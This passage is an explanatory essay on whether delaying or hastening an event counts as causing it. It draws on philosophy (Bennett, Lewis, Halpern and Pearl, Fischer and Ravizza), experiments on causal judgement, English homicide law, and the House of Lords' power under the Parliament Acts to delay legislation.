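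Bennett introduced the case in which April rain delays a forest fire from May to June. He thinks no theory should persuade us that delaying a fire, even by a minute, is causing one. But something that makes a forest burn sooner does cause a fire, and we blame the lightning without first asking whether the forest would have burned in some other year. Bennett argues that we think the same way about quarrels, landslides and traffic jams.

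Bennett supports this with a guessing game. Someone tells you that a man's movement affected the time at which a stone fell off a wall, and that everyone who saw it agrees about whether he caused the fall. You can't yet guess what they think. If you then hear that the stone would otherwise have fallen later, you will guess that they think he caused the fall, but if you hear that it would otherwise have fallen earlier, you will guess that they think he didn't.

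Something that delays an event can also cause it. In one of Bennett's examples, a patient is minutes away from dying of a blood clot. A massage shifts the clot and saves him for the moment, but it also sets off a different process that kills him two hours later. The massage both delayed and caused his death. But a delayer seems to need some further connection to the event to be a cause, while a hastener doesn't.

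### Why the simplest test fails

According to the simplest *counterfactual* test of causation, one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. Applying this test to the rain requires knowing whether the fire that would have happened in May is the same event as the fire that happened in June. Lawrence Lombard argued in a 1986 book that an event's time is essential to it, so a fire at any other time would have been a different fire. The test's result depends on whether he is right.

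| View of events | Is a hastener a cause? | Is a delayer a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| An event could not have happened at any other time | Yes | Yes |
| An event could have happened earlier or later | No | No |
| An event could have happened earlier, but not later | Yes | No |

Only the last view matches what people say, and Bennett shows that it leads to a contradiction. Two people are standing on a wall that a wrecking ball is about to hit. One of them tries to kick a pebble off the wall first. Consider two ways this could go:

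- The kick connects and the pebble falls. Without the kick, the other person would have pushed the kicker, and the ball would have knocked the pebble off a few seconds later.
- The other person pushes the kicker, who misses, and the ball knocks the pebble off. Without the push, the kick would have connected.

In the first version, the kick hastened the fall and therefore caused it, so the test requires the later fall to be a different event from the earlier one. In the second version, the push delayed the fall and didn't cause it, so the test requires the two falls to be the same event. But both versions compare the same two falls, so these requirements contradict each other.

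The problem is that whether a fall counts as earlier or later depends on which fall we start from, while whether the two falls are the same event does not. We could try always starting from the fall that actually happens, but Bennett objects that a person deciding whether to kick doesn't yet know which fall that will be. And if the push does happen, we still want to say that the kick would otherwise have caused the pebble to fall.

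Another way to save the test is to replace sameness with a kind of resemblance that can hold in only one direction. Bennett thinks this is coherent but contrived. Every event would resemble a vast number of earlier ones in the required way, but hardly any of them would resemble it. The only reason to believe in such a relation would be to save the test.

This is a strong argument against a test that depends on which events are the same, but it doesn't affect other counterfactual questions. We can ask whether the pebble would have fallen by noon, or ever, without deciding whether two falls are one event. Bennett lists one way to avoid the problem as applying counterfactuals to states of affairs and giving up on individual events. Control over the outcome avoids it in the same way, since it concerns only the probabilities of a process's end states.

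### Rather than later or never

Bennett himself holds that the asymmetry is part of what "cause" means. To cause a fire is to make something burn at a certain time *rather than later or never*. Lightning does this even if the forest would otherwise have burned the next year. The rain delayed the forest fire from May to June, so on this view it did not cause the fire.

On this definition, the everyday verb "cause", like a discounted score, does not distinguish between changing whether something happens and changing when. In the hold-or-release example, releasing raises the discounted score of the end state because the process ends sooner. It would also raise the score if the process would otherwise never have ended. Someone who says that releasing caused the process to end could be describing either case.

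Bennett's formula fits the way people talk but doesn't explain why they talk that way. One possible explanation is that delayers are causes, but calling them causes is misleading. If a nurse's therapy postpones a patient's stroke by a month, perhaps "the therapy caused the stroke" is true but sounds wrong because it suggests that the nurse did harm. Bennett asks why it would suggest harm unless "caused" already implied that the stroke came sooner. Listeners might assume that it came sooner if hasteners were much more common than delayers, but Bennett thinks they plainly aren't.

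Lewis gives a better explanation in *Causation As Influence*, citing a 1992 paper by Penelope Mackie. Something that delays an event often does so by preventing an earlier version of it, which would have prevented the later one. The rain prevented a fire in May that would have left nothing to burn in June, so it prevented one fire and helped to cause another. If we assume that it can't have done both, we say that it prevented the fire.

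An obvious objection is that hasteners prevent things too. A camper whose match burns the forest down in May has prevented a fire in June, yet nobody would give the camper credit for that. The difference may be that delaying an event prevents it for as long as the delay lasts, while hastening it never prevents it for any time. Because of the rain, the forest stood for a month in which it would otherwise have already burned down. The match never kept the forest standing when it would otherwise have burned down.

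This explains why we are reluctant to call the rain a cause, but it doesn't show whether we are right. Delayers may not be causes, or they may be causes and we just think of the word "prevented" first.

### Counting every difference

Lewis starts from a case of hastening and concludes that delayers are causes. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done the same a moment later. Her throw fails the simplest test of causation, because the bottle would have shattered anyway. In 1998 L. A. Paul proposed counting an event as a cause if, without it, the effect would not have occurred *or would have occurred later*. Suzy's throw passes this test, but Billy's doesn't. If we treat a May fire and a June fire as the same event, Paul's wording also excludes the rain that delayed the fire.

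Lewis saw no reason to favour hasteners over delayers, so he replaced "later" with "at a different time", and Paul accepted the change. Lewis then questioned why time should be special, and added differences in how the effect occurs. In his final version, one event *influences* another if changing whether, when or how the first occurs would change whether, when or how the second occurs. On this account, a cause is anything connected to its effect by a chain of such influences.

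Lewis applies this to Ned Kelly, the Australian outlaw whose wounds doctors treated so that he would live long enough to hang. Lewis counts the doctors, along with the judge and the hangman, as joint causes of Kelly's actual death. He accepts the same conclusion about the forest. The April rain is a cause of the forest being unburnt in June, which is a cause of the June fire, so the rain is a cause of the fire.

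Lewis is somewhat ambivalent about this, but suspects that our resistance rests on mistakes. We notice that the rain prevented a fire and infer that it can't have caused one. We confuse what rain generally does for forests with what it did on this occasion. We also give weight to the fact that the forest would have burned anyway, even though the bottle would have shattered anyway too. He adds that historians trace chains of causes across long periods without knowing whether the result would have happened regardless.

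The usual objection is that this view counts far too many things as causes. If a victim eats a large dinner before taking poison, the poison enters the blood more slowly, so the dinner counts as a cause of the death. Even a distant planet slightly changes the path of Suzy's rock. Lewis replies that we may ignore negligible differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust.

That reply works for the planet but not for the rain. The rain delayed the fire by a month, while Suzy's throw may have hastened the shattering by only a fraction of a second. So the size of the rain's influence can't explain why people refuse to call it a cause, and Lewis has to treat their refusal as an error.

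The breadth of his account is less of a problem if we want to describe an agent's powers. Someone who can hold off a fire for a month has an influence worth recording. But knowing they have this influence doesn't tell us whether they could have saved the forest. Measuring information about a whole path, rather than an end state, has the same drawback.

### Fire, or fire in June?

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2000) object to Lewis's inference that if something made a result come about in one way rather than another, it caused the result. They think the rain caused there to be a fire in June but did not cause the fire.

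Their method describes a situation with variables and equations that determine each variable from others. Roughly, an event is a cause of an outcome if changing the event would change the outcome, perhaps with some other variables set to values they didn't actually have. A further condition excludes settings that would disrupt the process by which the cause produced its effect.

The forest model has three variables. The first records whether it rained heavily in April, and the second records which months had storms. The third has three values: no fire, a fire in May, and a fire in June.

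| Electrical storms | Without April rain | With April rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | No fire | No fire |
| May only | Fire in May | No fire |
| June only | Fire in June | Fire in June |
| Both months | Fire in May | Fire in June |

The last row shows what happened. Without the rain, the forest would have burned in May instead of June, so the rain is a cause of there being a fire in June. It isn't a cause of there being a fire at all, because there is no row in which the forest burns with the rain but wouldn't burn without it.

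By the same method, a hastener can be a cause of the fire itself. Suppose again that the camper's match burns the forest in May, and that lightning would otherwise have burned it in June. If the lightning is a variable, we can consider what would happen without it. The forest would then burn if the match were lit and survive if it weren't, so the match is a cause of the fire. This gives us Bennett's asymmetry without our having to decide whether a May fire and a June fire are the same event.

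But if we take the June lightning as given, the forest burns whether or not the camper drops the match. The match is then a cause only of the fire's happening in May. Halpern and Pearl discuss a similar case in which a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a wall with a window behind it. The catch is a cause of the window's staying intact if the wall might not have been there, but not if we take the wall as given.

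A finer division of time can have the opposite effect and turn a delayer into a cause. Suppose a noise makes Suzy throw her rock slightly later, though still before Billy. Halpern and Pearl give the model separate variables for whether a rock hits the bottle at each moment and whether the bottle is broken at that moment. The noise then counts as a cause of the bottle's breaking, because the model allows a strange situation in which a rock hits the bottle at the earlier moment and leaves it whole. If Billy also doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if the noise has delayed Suzy. To avoid this result, Halpern and Pearl let the modeller rule out situations that are too unreasonable to consider.

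The route to an outcome raises the same issue as its timing. Suppose an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right one, and the tracks meet again further on. If the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, the switch isn't a cause of the train's arrival. If it has a separate variable for each track, the modeller can consider a fault on the left track alone. The switch is then a cause of the arrival, because it would have saved the train from that fault.

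Halpern and Pearl acknowledge that the choice of model is ultimately subjective, and they see this as a strength because it focuses debate on what the model should contain. This seems right for the rain. "Did it cause a fire in June rather than May?" and "Did it cause a fire rather than no fire?" have different but clear answers. But the method leaves open which question people have in mind when they ask what caused "the fire", and which backup causes they are prepared to imagine away. That part of the puzzle becomes a problem of choosing variables.

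Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation. He thinks philosophers should describe the many ways events can depend on each other. On that approach, we can say that the rain delayed the burning, prevented a May fire and made a June fire possible, and there may be nothing left to discover about whether it was "really" a cause.

### How easily could the event have failed?

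In 2018 the philosopher Caroline Touborg proposed calling something a cause only if it makes its effect more secure, meaning that the effect could more easily have failed to occur without it. Hasteners usually pass this test, because when an event happens sooner, there is less time for something to prevent it. With the match, the forest fire no longer depends on a June storm that might not come. Delayers usually fail because they allow more time for prevention, as when the rain gave rangers an extra month to clear the dead wood.

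The hold-or-release example with a possible repair roughly illustrates security. Holding leaves more time for a repair than releasing does, so it makes the original ending easier to avoid. The illustration is only rough because security depends on how easily things could have gone differently, not just on probability.

The usual verdicts should reverse when a delay makes an event more likely to happen. Suppose a space agency will cancel a mission if the weather prevents a launch on the chosen day. The chance of suitable weather is 30% on Tuesday and 90% on Wednesday. If the director delays the launch from Tuesday to Wednesday and it goes ahead, it sounds natural to say that the rocket flew because of the postponement. If the director instead hastens the launch from Wednesday to Tuesday and it still goes ahead, we would more readily say that the rocket flew in spite of the change.

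These cases suggest that people care about more than whether an event is hastened or delayed. Both of the director's decisions changed the chance that the launch would ever happen, so the director had control over the outcome. The security test can therefore explain some ordinary judgements about delay, because someone who can delay an event often has power over the outcome too.

The test of whether something makes an event more certain to occur is harder to apply when the event is bound to occur anyway. Everyone dies, so smoking can't make it more certain that a smoker will die at some time, yet smoking causes deaths. We could apply the test to the particular death, or to death before the age of 70, since either might not have occurred. But then we have to decide how much an event's time can change before it becomes a different event, or whether to include the date in the description of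 the outcome.

### How people judge hasteners and delayers

*Causing time* (Greville, Buehner and Johansen, 2020) describes a 1986 experiment in which a light was bound to come on, but pressing a key could change when. The researchers asked participants whether pressing the key affected the light's coming on, not whether it affected the time. Participants gave higher causal ratings when the key made the light come on sooner than when it delayed the light or had no effect on its timing.

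In a 2007 experiment by Greville and Buehner, participants compared deaths among treated and untreated bacteria over five days. Even when the total number of deaths was the same in both groups, participants judged that the treatment killed bacteria if the deaths came earlier and protected them if the deaths came later. This fits the idea that people see delaying as a kind of preventing.

However, those participants might have been considering what would happen after the fifth day. *Evidence from the future* (2024), which reports three similar experiments, points out that people can infer the shape of a treatment's effect and use it to predict outcomes after the measurements stop. If they expect the early difference to continue, they may think the treatment changes the eventual number of deaths as well as their timing.

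Greville, Buehner and Johansen removed this ambiguity by asking about timing directly. They told 38 students that a shape on a screen would light up exactly once in every ten-second trial, whatever the students did. Pressing a button could make it light up two or four seconds earlier in some conditions, or later in others. After each set of 20 trials, the students said whether the button hastened or delayed the lighting, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to do so.

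The average rating was 41 for bringing the light forward and 38 for delaying it, which is not a significant difference. The researchers recorded ratings for delays as negative numbers only to mark the direction. The students rated the button higher when it was more likely to change the timing. They also rated four-second changes higher than two-second ones, although they were told to ignore the size of the change. So people seem able to detect delays as well as hastening, at least in simple cases. If they are less willing to call a delayer a cause, it's probably not because they fail to notice the delay.

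*Identifying “when” and “whether” causation* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can tell changes in timing from changes in whether events happen. 120 people watched videos of planes taking off or strawberries being picked about every 1.5 seconds. An alarm sounded after 10 seconds, and the video continued for another 20. Participants then chose between five explanations of what had happened after the alarm, so guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Another 120 people saw the same events laid out on a timeline.

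| What happened after the alarm | Correct with videos | Correct with timelines |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 68% | 75% |
| Extra events | 41% | 43% |
| Some events prevented | 42% | 59% |
| Some events hastened | 41% | 63% |
| Some events delayed | 45% | 55% |

When the video contained extra events, 37% of answers were "hastening", nearly as many as the correct ones. When some events had been prevented, 39% of answers were "delaying". The two patterns in each pair start the same way. Extra events and hastened events both produce a burst after the alarm, but hastening leaves a gap later because some events have already happened. Prevention and delay both begin with a gap, but only delay is followed by a burst.

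Gong and colleagues suggest two reasons for these mistakes. Participants may have reasoned that the missing events could still occur after the video ended, which is sensible because 20 seconds of data can't rule it out. Or they may have misperceived the later part of the video, so that a return to the normal rate looked like a gap after a burst. The timelines ended at the same point as the videos, yet they reduced the tendency to mistake prevention for delay, which supports the second explanation.

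A follow-up, *Temporal and Existential Causation* (2026), attributes answers about the videos to fast perception and answers about the timelines to slower reasoning about what would otherwise have happened. It also reports that people answered differently depending on whether the options were causal verbs or descriptions of the causes. The philosophers' examples rely on causal verbs too. People who reject "the rain caused the fire" might still agree that, without the rain, there would have been no fire in June.

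## Who is responsible for an outcome that was coming anyway?

Everyone dies, so a murderer can't change whether the victim ends up dead. If "dead" is the only end state, it has probability 1 whatever the murderer does. By the test for control over the outcome, the murderer then controls only the timing, like the hold-or-release agent. Few acts are worse than murder, so this is a serious objection to judging people's influence by end states alone.

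One response is to define the outcome as including its date. The victim was already certain to die, but the murderer made it certain that the death would happen by Friday. English law takes much the same approach. Philosophers disagree more about whether a person can also be responsible for the fact that the victim dies at all.

### Hastening a death in English law

In *R v Dyson* (1908), a father had injured his young child, who already had meningitis and would soon have died of it. The Court of Criminal Appeal held that if the injuries hastened the death, the father had caused it despite the meningitis. The court still quashed his conviction because the trial judge had let the jury rely on injuries inflicted more than a year and a day before the death, which the law then did not allow.

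*A Comment on Moor's Case* (Smith, 2000) gives the general rule that any acceleration of death is a cause of it. Smith suggests that a judge could ask jurors whether they are sure that, without the defendant's act, the victim would not have died at that time. If they are, it doesn't matter that the victim would have died soon afterwards. The rule does not depend on how much life the victim lost, which is all that a count of life-years would measure.

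Courts have found this rule hard to apply to doctors whose painkillers shorten a dying patient's life. In 1957 Dr John Bodkin Adams stood trial for murdering a patient. The judge, Patrick Devlin, told the jury that "no people of common sense" would say a doctor had caused a death if it came at eleven o'clock instead of twelve, or on Monday instead of Tuesday. The jury acquitted Adams. In 1999 the judge at Dr David Moor's trial said that an injection caused a death if it "contributed significantly" to it. Smith points out that jurors might not consider five minutes, an hour or even a day significant.

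Mr Justice Mars-Jones was stricter. Hodgkinson reports in *Euthanasia* that he warned that doctors may not "play God" by cutting a life short to end suffering, and that the law protects every minute of life.

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré had some sympathy for the idea that a doctor who injects a dying patient with a painkiller might accelerate the death without causing it, but they ultimately relied on the doctor's duty to relieve pain. A relative who gave the same injection would bring the death forward by just as much but would have no such duty. As Smith argues, the doctor and the relative must therefore differ in what the law permits them to do, not in what they cause.

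On Smith's reading of Moor's case, a doctor who knows that a drug will significantly shorten a patient's life has a defence to murder if the purpose is to give what the doctor believes is proper treatment for pain. This defence did not cover Dr Nigel Cox, who injected a 70-year-old woman in great pain with potassium chloride, which stopped her heart. A jury convicted him of attempted murder. A medical expert later said that a large dose of sedative would have been lawful. Smith notes that the effect on the patient might have been much the same, so the legal limit depends more on the doctor's purpose and choice of drug than on when the patient dies.

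### Could the murderer have prevented it?

In 1978 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen distinguished between two kinds of consequence, particular events, such as the death that a certain gunshot caused, and general states of affairs, such as the fact that the mayor is dead. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) distinguishes them by their causes. A different causal path would have led to a different particular event, but it could have led to the same state of affairs.

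Van Inwagen holds that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they were once able to act in a way that would have prevented it. Fischer (1998), in *Moral Responsibility and the Metaphysics of Free Will*, discusses one of van Inwagen's examples. A man is supposed to take a serum upriver to a village with the plague, but he gets drunk and misses the only boat. Soon after leaving, the boat hits a rock and sinks. Hundreds of villagers die, and the man isn't responsible for their deaths, because they would have died even if he had caught the boat.

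Murderers escape less blame under this principle than it seems. A murderer could not have kept the victim alive forever, but could have prevented the victim from being dead on Friday. Van Inwagen can therefore blame the murderer for the fact that the victim was dead on Friday, as well as for the particular death.

Everyday blame, too, is usually for an outcome at a particular time. In *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, van Inwagen (2025) describes a man who promises to feed a friend's cat and doesn't. The owner comes home to find that it has starved. Van Inwagen thinks the owner would naturally say it was the man's fault that the cat was dead. It would be a poor excuse that the cat would have died eventually, because the owner means that the cat is dead *now*.

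### When a backup cause is waiting

Van Inwagen's principle is harder to defend in cases where even the date was settled. In an example from Fischer and Ravizza, Sam decides to shoot the mayor at a meeting. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him shoot if he wavers. Sam never wavers, so the device does nothing. Sam could not have prevented the shooting, but he seems fully responsible for it.

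Harry Frankfurt introduced cases of this kind in 1969 to attack the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes this principle as a standard assumption in Greek, medieval and early modern thought.

Fischer and Ravizza also describe two assassins who don't know about each other and shoot a president at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed the president. If responsibility for the president's death requires the power to prevent it, neither assassin is responsible, and so nobody is. Fischer finds this highly implausible. Van Inwagen could still blame each assassin for firing, but it would be strange if adding a second assassin meant that nobody was responsible for the fact that the president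 is dead.

Robert Heinaman proposed a different test in 1986. On his view, people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that at least partly explains it. Sam's shot explains why the mayor is dead but not why the mayor is mortal, just as breaking a glass doesn't explain why the glass was brittle.

Heinaman also proposed that if someone is responsible for a fact, they are responsible for the broader fact that either it or some falsehood is true. Sam is responsible for shooting the mayor unaided, so he is also responsible for the fact that he shot the mayor either unaided or because of the device, even though he could not have prevented this broader fact.

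Fischer and Ravizza give a good counterexample. Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she deflects it to a less crowded part of the city. She is responsible for its hitting that district. If we use "or" to join that fact to the false statements that the missile hit some other district, the result is that it hit Washington somewhere, and Joan isn't responsible for that.

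The same argument works with dates. Someone who delays a fire from May to June is responsible for the fact that it happened in June. If we use "or" to join this fact to the false statements that the fire happened in May, July or any other month, we get the fact that it happened at some time. By Heinaman's principle, the delayer would be responsible for this too, even if they did everything possible to save the forest. Joan's power is much like that of an agent who controls only when an outcome occurs, except that she chooses a place instead of a time.

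Fischer and Ravizza think Joan's case also refutes Heinaman's main test, because her action helps to explain why the missile hit Washington as much as Sam's helps to explain why the mayor is dead. Heinaman could reply that Joan's action explains only where the missile landed. But Sam's shot made no difference to whether somebody shot the mayor either, so Heinaman would need another reason to treat the two cases differently.

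### Results that come through the agent's own process

Fischer and Ravizza find that reason in the process that actually produced the result. On their account, a person can be responsible for an inevitable consequence if the process leading to it is responsive in two ways:

- The person's way of deciding must be capable of responding to reasons. Keeping the same way of deciding, there must be some possible situation in which the person has a reason to act differently and does so.
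- The result must depend on the action. If the person had acted differently, and nothing had started another route to the result that didn't actually start, the result would not have happened.

They add that the person must not have acted solely because the result seemed unavoidable.

Sam meets the conditions, because he was deliberating normally, and without his shot or Jack's intervention the mayor would have lived. Joan fails the second condition, because the missile was already on its way and would have hit Washington whatever she did. Fischer treats the man who missed the boat the same way. If the boat sinks, catching it would not have helped the villagers. But if the boat arrives safely, and the only thing that would have kept him from catching it was a device that would have made him get drunk anyway, he is responsible for their deaths.

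To see how these accounts treat timing, suppose a woman has cancer and would die of it on Friday. In one version, her nephew poisons her and she dies on the Monday before. In another, her son has doctors keep her alive against her wishes until the following Friday, when the cancer kills her.

| Account | Is the nephew responsible for her dying at all? | Is the son responsible for her dying at all? | Is each responsible for when she dies? |
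|---|---|---|---|
| Van Inwagen | No | No | Yes |
| Heinaman | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Depends on how we treat the cancer | No | Yes |

Heinaman's test gives different results for the two men because the poison seems to explain her death, while the extra treatment explains only why she died later. Similarly, people are ordinarily reluctant to call something that delays an event a cause of it.

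Fischer and Ravizza ask us to imagine that the nephew doesn't poison her, and to leave out any other event that would start another route to her death. If the organ failure that would have killed her on Friday counts as such an event, we leave it out, she survives in the imagined case, and the nephew is responsible for her dying. If the cancer had already started that route, the organ failure stays in, like Elizabeth's missile, and he isn't responsible. They admit that the idea of an event that starts a process is "fuzzy around the edges".

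If the nephew had poisoned a healthy woman instead, the disease that would have killed her decades later might not have started. On this account, he could then be responsible for her dying at all, although she was bound to die eventually. This is less odd if, as Fischer suggests, a killer can be responsible for the fact that the victim died without being responsible for the fact that the victim *had* to die somehow.

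It is clearer that the son is responsible only for the date, because the cancer was already under way and did kill her. But under Fischer and Ravizza's accounts, delaying an outcome doesn't in itself limit responsibility in this way. An agent that releases the hold-or-release process hastens an end that the same process would have reached anyway, so it too is responsible only for the date.

Storrs-Fox (2025), in *Inability, fallibility, and the positive case for PAP*, reports that there is still no consensus on whether Frankfurt's examples of backup causes work. Van Inwagen's latest argument doesn't rely on the principle Frankfurt attacked and starts instead from advice. If a surgeon would reverse any decision a man made to stay at home and feed the cat, "you should feed the cat" can't be the right advice, because the man is unable to follow it. On this argument, if nobody is ever able to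 act otherwise, nobody ever fails to do what they should have done, and nothing is anyone's fault. Someone who is certain that Sam is to blame can reject that conclusion, and with it the premise about advice. The disagreement matters little for most murders, because the killer could have walked away.

### Failing to delay

A person can also change the date of a death by doing nothing. In Fischer's *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (1997), John sees a child struggling in the sea and can't be bothered to help. He doesn't know that sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John is to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, because the child would have drowned anyway.

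Suppose John could have thrown a float that would have kept the child alive for another hour, with no chance of rescue. He still isn't responsible for failing to save the child, but he is responsible for the loss of that hour. Whether the law would hold him liable depends partly on whether he had a duty to help, as parents do. In *Regina v. Senior*, reproduced on animallaw.info, the judge told jurors to ask whether a lack of medical help had "caused or accelerated" a child's death. On that wording, it could be enough that treatment would have kept the child alive longer, even without a cure.

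Proving what treatment would have done can be difficult. *Causation in homicide* (Rasiah, 2024) describes the 2020 appeal of Ceon Broughton, who had supplied his girlfriend with drugs and failed to get help when she became ill. A medical expert put her chance of survival with prompt treatment at 90%. The Court of Appeal quashed Broughton's manslaughter conviction because a 90% chance didn't prove that his failure was a significant cause of her death. In an earlier case, *Misra* (2004), the court had let the jury resolve a similar doubt. Rasiah argues that the newer approach makes it very hard to prosecute people who fail to help. The evidence in Broughton's case concerned whether treatment would have saved her, which is harder to prove than that it would have prolonged her life a little.

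A person can control when someone dies without being to blame for the death. In *Airedale NHS Trust v Bland* (1993), the House of Lords allowed doctors to withdraw treatment from a man in a persistent vegetative state. Withdrawing it affected when he died, but the judges held that the doctors had no duty to go on treating him.

### Guidance and regulative control

Fischer uses a car to distinguish two kinds of control. A driver who steers the car to the right has *guidance control* of the turn. A driver who could also have steered it to the left has *regulative control*, which requires a real alternative. Suppose the steering has a hidden fault that would send the car to the right, in exactly the same way, if the driver tried to steer it anywhere else. The driver steers right, and the steering works normally. This driver has guidance control without regulative control, and Fischer argues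 that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility.

The driver with the faulty steering has no control over timing, because the car would have made the same turn at the same moment anyway. So guidance control doesn't require control over timing.

Control over timing doesn't require guidance control of the end state either. The hold-or-release agent has no guidance control over whether the process ends, because it will end whatever the agent does. The agent also lacks regulative control over this, because no other end state is possible.

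The agent does have regulative control over *when* the process ends. Control over timing is therefore one kind of regulative control, but a person can have other kinds without it. The committee chair with a casting vote can decide whether a motion passes but can't change when the meeting closes. We therefore have to specify what someone has regulative control over when we say they have it.

A murderer usually has regulative control over when the victim dies, but not over whether the victim ever dies. If the victim would otherwise have lived another forty years, the timing is what matters. The killer is fully to blame for it, and the fact that the victim would have died eventually is no excuse. Someone who chooses between two hymns for the funeral controls which of two outcomes occurs, but that choice matters far less.

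## What has a body with only the power to delay been able to change?

Since 1911, Britain's House of Lords has been able to delay most bills but not block them. Its members (peers) are unelected, while voters choose the members of the House of Commons (MPs). The two chambers normally have to agree on a bill's text before it can become law, but the Commons can eventually pass most bills alone. More than a century of legislation therefore lets us test what a body can change through delay.

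### The Parliament Acts

Until the early twentieth century, the Lords could veto any bill. In 1909 peers rejected the Liberal government's budget, which set off a constitutional crisis that lasted through two general elections. According to UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1911*, peers gave up most of their veto in August 1911, by 131 votes to 114.

Under the 1911 Act, a bill could become law without the Lords' consent once the Commons had passed it in three successive sessions, each usually about a year long, over at least two years. A second Act, in 1949, reduced the requirement to two sessions and one year. The year runs from the bill's second reading, its first main debate in the Commons, to the day MPs pass it again in the next session. The bill must also reach the Lords at least a month before each session ends. In practice, the minimum delay is 13 months, according to the Hansard Society's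 *The Parliament Act 1911* (2024).

| Type of legislation | Power of the Lords |
|---|---|
| Bills only about tax or public spending ("money bills") | Delay for a month |
| Most other bills that start in the Commons | Delay for about a year |
| Bills that extend a parliament beyond five years | Veto |
| Bills that start in the Lords | Veto |
| Private bills, which apply only to particular people or organisations | Veto |
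| Rules that ministers make under existing Acts | Veto |

The Lords' veto over longer parliaments stops a government from using its Commons majority to put off an election. New World Encyclopedia's *Parliament Acts* describes a possible way round it, in which the Commons uses the 1911 Act first to remove the veto and then to extend its own term. The Commons used the 1911 Act to amend that same Act in 1949, although a House of Lords Library note records that some constitutional lawyers doubted whether this was legal. The courts upheld the 1949 Act in 2005, but several of the judges said that the Commons could not use the 1911 Act to remove the veto.

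### Seven Acts without consent

UK Parliament's *The Parliament Acts* lists seven bills, apart from money bills, that have become law without the Lords' consent.

| Act | First introduced | Became law | What the delay changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government of Ireland Act | 1912 | 1914 | Probably the result |
| Welsh Church Act | 1912 | 1914 | The date and some of the terms |
| Parliament Act | 1947 | 1949 | The date |
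| War Crimes Act | 1990 | 1991 | The date |
| European Parliamentary Elections Act | 1997 | 1999 | The date |
| Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act | 1998 | 2000 | The date |
| Hunting Act | 2002 | 2004 | The date |

The last four Acts allowed trials in Britain for certain war crimes committed during the Second World War, introduced party lists for European elections, lowered the age of consent for gay men from 18 to 16, and banned hunting with dogs. The delays mattered to some people, such as gay men who were 16 or 17 at the time, but MPs got the laws they had voted for. Peers insisted four times that voters should be able to choose individual candidates in European elections, but the 1999 elections still used party lists.

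The Labour government shortened the delay the Lords could impose through the 1949 Act because it feared they would hold up its plans to nationalise industries. Its Iron and Steel Bill became law without relying on the shorter delay, as UK Parliament notes.

The Welsh Church Act ended the Church of England's official status in Wales. Parliament suspended it during the First World War, and by the time it took effect in 1920 another Act had given the church better financial terms.

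### Irish home rule

The Government of Ireland Act 1914 would have given Ireland home rule, with a parliament in Dublin for domestic affairs while Ireland remained part of the United Kingdom. The Liberal government introduced the bill in April 1912. The Commons passed it in January 1913, and the Lords rejected it two weeks later. Both houses did the same in July. When the Commons passed the bill a third time in May 1914, the Lords could no longer block it.

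By then there was a risk of civil war in Ireland. Unionists in the northern province of Ulster, who wanted London to keep governing them, had founded a militia in January 1913, and nationalists founded their own that November. In April 1914 the unionists smuggled in about 25,000 rifles. Ministers were now willing to let parts of Ulster opt out for a time, but they couldn't put this into the bill without the Lords' agreement, because the 1911 Act applies only if the text stays the same. They introduced a second bill to amend the first, and the Lords rewrote it to exclude the whole of Ulster permanently. Talks at Buckingham Palace in July failed.

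Britain entered the First World War on 4 August 1914. Home rule became law on 18 September, but an accompanying Act suspended it for a year or until the war ended, whichever came later. In 1916 republicans launched the Easter Rising. Britain executed its leaders, which led many nationalists to see home rule as too little. Sinn Féin, a party that wanted full independence, won 73 of Ireland's 105 seats in 1918. In 1920 Parliament replaced the 1914 Act, which had never taken effect, with one that created separate parliaments for the north and south. Most of Ireland left the United Kingdom in 1922.

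Without the Lords' power of delay, home rule could have become law in January 1913, a year and a half before the war. Under today's rules, it could have become law that July. So the second year of delay, which Parliament abolished in 1949, was enough to postpone home rule until after the war began.

It's less clear that home rule would have survived if it had come sooner. Nearly half a million unionists signed pledges against it in September 1912, before the Lords had voted on it, so an Act in 1913 might have started a civil war. Historians don't attribute the result to the Lords alone. Patricia Jalland's *The Liberals and Ireland* (1980) blames ministers for not dealing with Ulster in the original bill. In a 1997 essay, Alvin Jackson doubts that home rule enacted in 1912 would have brought a lasting peace. The delay kept home rule from beginning before the war and probably contributed to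 the Act's failure, but nobody can say how much.

### Why governments give way

The seven Acts are the cases in which the two chambers failed to compromise. More often, the government accepts amendments to avoid the delay, even though it could pass its bill unamended by waiting.

Suppose a bill is worth 100 to the government if it passes now and 90 if it passes a year later. Early in a parliament, ministers should accept amendments that reduce the bill's value to them by less than 10. In the parliament's last year, the delay would run past the next election. The Institute for Government's *The Parliament Acts* explains that an election between the two sessions makes no formal difference, but that a new government or a changed Commons may drop the bill. If the government has a 60% chance of winning and its opponents would drop the bill, waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, so ministers should accept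 amendments that reduce the bill's value by up to 46. If they are certain to lose, the power to delay has the same effect as a veto.

Governments have sometimes started to use the Parliament Acts and then reached agreement with the Lords. The UK Parliament lists three bills that ministers reintroduced in a second session and the Lords then accepted. One of them, which nationalised the aircraft and shipbuilding industries in 1977, passed after the government removed ship-repair companies from it.

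A deadline can have the same effect early in a parliament. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised to protect workers against unfair dismissal from their first day. Peers repeatedly voted for a six-month qualifying period. Ministers accepted it in November 2025 because they wanted the rest of the Employment Rights Bill to become law in time for changes planned for April 2026. The bill passed in December 2025.

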